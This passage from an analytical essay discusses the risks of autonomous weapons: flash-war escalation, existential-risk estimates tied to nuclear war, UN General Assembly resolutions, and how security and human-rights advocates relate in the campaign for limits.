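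Scharre takes this danger much more seriously than he took the film. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, the directive that Heyns praised in 2013. He compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Regulators responded to such crashes with circuit breakers that suspend trading in a stock whose price moves too fast. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such device and that a "flash war" would be disastrous. He raised the issue again in a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

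Better engineering may not solve the problem. Commanders want their own weapons to be predictable, but Aguirre points out that an enemy can exploit a predictable machine, so each side has a reason to build machines whose behaviour is hard to foresee. A machine that pauses or backs down may also lose. Requiring every weapon to be reliable would not help much if the problem came from how two reliable weapons interacted.

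The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has yet seen a flash war. Altmann and Sauer extrapolated from the Cold War and from remotely controlled drones, and Scharre reasoned from stock markets. Armies also have a reason to keep people in control, because automated weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could stop them. Speed matters most when opponents are close together. During the Cold War, ballistic missiles gave governments 10 to 30 minutes' warning, and faster drones do not shorten a missile's flight. The argument therefore explains how a skirmish could start by accident better than it explains how one would become a nuclear war, because people would normally still have to decide to use nuclear weapons.

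However, they would have to decide quickly, possibly on the advice of machines. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose screens showed five American missiles approaching in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and judged correctly that the system was faulty. His case supports keeping a person in the decision, as Heyns wanted, but for a different reason. Heyns thought a human being should deliberate out of respect for the person about to die. Petrov's deliberation mattered because it gave him time to doubt the machine, not because anyone's dignity was at issue.

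Later work has focused more on the politics of going to war. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that machines already replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which puts fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk and so makes an offensive war politically easier to wage. Heyns had opened his 2013 report with the same worry. Aguirre's sceptical reader thought that incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died in them. Scharre is less hopeful about wars fought by machines because he thinks "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end".

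There is also recent evidence of how much armies value speed. Human Rights Watch describes ASGARD, a British prototype tested in Estonia in 2025, whose developers said it cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. Senior American officials credited targeting with artificial intelligence for much of the pace of the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. In both cases, software helps people choose targets, so this is evidence of the pressure Altmann and Sauer described, but not yet of armies giving in to it completely.

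### Whether the weapons are an existential risk

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Aguirre wrote for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, because he had the impression that many of them thought autonomous weapons unimportant. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian had told them not to spend effort on a ban.

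Aguirre's main argument concerned the probability of nuclear war. He used estimates that put the chance of a war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5 and 20 per cent, and the deaths from such a war at one to seven billion. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and roughly 150 million. He thought replacing soldiers with machines could never save that many lives.

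His sceptical reader replied that about 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, and that automation would save about 650,000 lives in three decades if it cut that number by a quarter. The reader conceded that a 10 per cent rise in the risk of nuclear war would still outweigh this, but considered such a rise too pessimistic. At Aguirre's lowest estimates, the expected deaths from nuclear war would equal the lives saved if the weapons raised the probability of such a war by about 13 per cent of its present value. At his highest, a rise of 0.05 per cent would be enough. Nobody can measure a new weapon's effect on the risk of nuclear war that finely, so the calculation mainly shows that a very small increase in that risk could outweigh all the soldiers' lives saved.

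Aguirre also saw governing these weapons as a rehearsal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most things people can. In both cases, governments may race each other, keep secrets and neglect safety, and the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give rival powers practice in agreeing on what machines may decide. The reader doubted that the landmine ban had taught anyone much about AGI and thought a ban on autonomous weapons would waste a chance to learn how to build such systems safely. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that developers would still have plenty of defensive and non-lethal systems to practise on. His reply is fair, but the rehearsal has not gone well so far, since more than a decade of talks in the CCW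 has not produced a treaty.

Turchin came closest to testing whether drone swarms could literally cause human extinction. Killing ten billion people with 30-dollar drones, at one death per drone, would require 300 billion dollars for the drones alone, excluding the cost of getting them to remote islands. He concluded that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if artificial general intelligence came late, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, and governments adopted swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. Even then, he thought swarms alone were unlikely to become an existential risk, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. Maas and colleagues likewise saw a greater danger in combining artificial intelligence with nuclear weapons.

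Autonomous weapons are an existential risk mainly because they could cause a nuclear war. Their use for mass killing is still a serious concern, since 100,000 deaths would be one of the worst massacres in decades, but preventing it calls for different rules than preventing nuclear war.

| Fear | Would more accurate machines reduce it? | Would a ban on weapons that target people reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
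| Killing by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Mass killing by a few people | No, they would make it easier to select victims | Yes, if governments also kept the parts and software from spreading |
| Accidental escalation | Only partly, since each side's machines would still surprise the other's | Little, since machines can start a fight with machines |
| Arms race | No | Partly, since states could still race to build weapons against vehicles and missiles |

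Aguirre would ban small anti-personnel drones first, which is close to what the ICRC and the campaign want on humanitarian grounds. He would exempt most automated missile defences and settle the cases in between by negotiation, including those most likely to cause an accidental war.

### From open letters to UN resolutions

The security warnings entered UN texts through the General Assembly. Governments warned of an arms race and proliferation in their 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. In the draft of the 2025 resolution (*Report of the First Committee*, 2025), they also expressed concern about "miscalculations" and the escalation of conflicts. They again affirmed that human rights law applies to the weapons, and took note of both an earlier Assembly resolution on military artificial intelligence and the Human Rights Council's resolution 51/22.

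The wording is weak evidence that the open letter or the film influenced governments, because Argentina had warned the Human Rights Council of an arms race two years before the letter. In the operative part, the Assembly asked states to consider security as well as legal, ethical, technological and humanitarian concerns. But it referred the drafting of an instrument to the CCW, whose experts omitted arms races.

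In November 2025 the First Committee also recommended a separate resolution on the "possible risks" of integrating artificial intelligence into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted another, on military artificial intelligence and its implications for international peace and security, as resolution 80/58. Governments therefore discussed the danger that Maas and colleagues considered gravest separately from autonomous weapons. This separation makes practical sense, because a computer that advises a president is not a weapon that selects targets. But even a fully successful treaty on autonomous weapons could leave that danger unaddressed.

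Governments set up the 80/58 process to discuss security, but rights language entered the discussion too. In its briefing for the June 2026 exchanges, Human Rights Watch complained that earlier declarations on military artificial intelligence referred only vaguely to "responsibility", which could obscure the duties states already have. It wanted such declarations to be specific about humanitarian and human rights law.

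The Assembly's 2025 resolution noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for negotiations on a binding treaty. When he and the president of the ICRC renewed their joint appeal, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) page carried the news under the heading "A Moral Red Line", which refers to morality rather than an arms race.

### Rivals or allies

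The people who gave these warnings mostly worked with those who talked about rights. The campaign welcomed the 2015 letter the day it was released and repeated its warnings about an arms race and the black market. The campaign also hosted the launch of "Slaughterbots" during the CCW talks in Geneva, according to Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. Xconomy mistook the film for the campaign's own production. When the Future of Life Institute (2021) released a sequel four years later, it asked its readers to sign Amnesty International's petition and supported the ICRC's call for a treaty. It also announced a panel with Richard Moyes of the campaign and a speaker from the ICRC.

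Several people made both kinds of argument. Asaro had argued in 2012 that only humans may decide to kill, and shortly after the letter appeared he wrote *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* for Scientific American. In 2016 Sauer described the strategic dangers to an arms-control readership, then called the violation of dignity "a more fundamental problem". Three years later, he and Rosert advised the campaign to put dignity first. Aguirre called delegating the decision to kill "a deep moral error", but added that such concerns were not foremost in terms of expected utility.

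Human Rights Watch was warier of some talk about arms races. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, wrote after the Munich Security Conference that people increasingly hyped artificial intelligence in China, Russia and the United States as a deadly competition. Wareham (2018) feared this could distort those countries' policies on autonomous weapons, and proposed concentrating on regulating autonomy in weapons, which she considered achievable. Horowitz's experiments give her some support, since Americans favoured the weapons more when they heard that others were developing them.

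But Wareham did not reject the security argument. In the same article she listed proliferation among the campaign's concerns and approvingly quoted a former NATO secretary-general who feared swarms of robots attacking a country. The campaign also hosts Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) on its website and recommends the article by Altmann and Sauer there, quoting their view that human control is sensible for "legal, ethical and strategic reasons".

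People who used these different vocabularies were allies, but their concerns could still compete for attention. Altmann and Sauer complained in 2017 that the weapons' effect on peace and stability had received little systematic study compared with legal and ethical questions. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* makes a similar complaint, that the strategic consequences "remain underexplored". In 2022, Maas and colleagues found that the debate had mostly been about whether the weapons violated humanitarian law, human rights law or dignity, and seldom about how many people they could kill. This supports the view that legal and moral language narrowed the debate. But in 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that the risk of instability had recently received less attention than superintelligence, so rights language cannot be the only reason people neglected that risk.

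Simmons-Edler and colleagues also differ from the campaign over the remedy. They wish nobody had developed the weapons, but think a ban has little chance because there are too many already and armies find them too useful. They propose limits on use, development and autonomy, so that the weapons support those operated by people rather than replace them. They stress that their case does not depend on ethical objections to removing humans from the decision. A government that cares nothing for the dignity of enemy soldiers could accept their case out of self-interest, but could also drop the limits once it felt confident of winning.

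### The reasons AI developers have given

People who build artificial intelligence have usually argued for limits on weapons by citing escalation or unreliability. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, endorsed the arms race argument when he signed the 2015 letter with 21 of his laboratory's staff. According to Wareham, Eric Schmidt of Google said in Munich in 2018 that the technologies had "serious errors in them" and should not make decisions about life. Schmidt's objection, like the campaign's early argument about distinction, would no longer hold if the errors were fixed, but the letter's argument would.

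Limits on autonomous weapons may also leave out much of what armies do with a developer's products. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used AI to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the 2026 campaign against Iran. They reportedly combined Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. If officers then decide on each strike, however quickly, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used in the UN talks.
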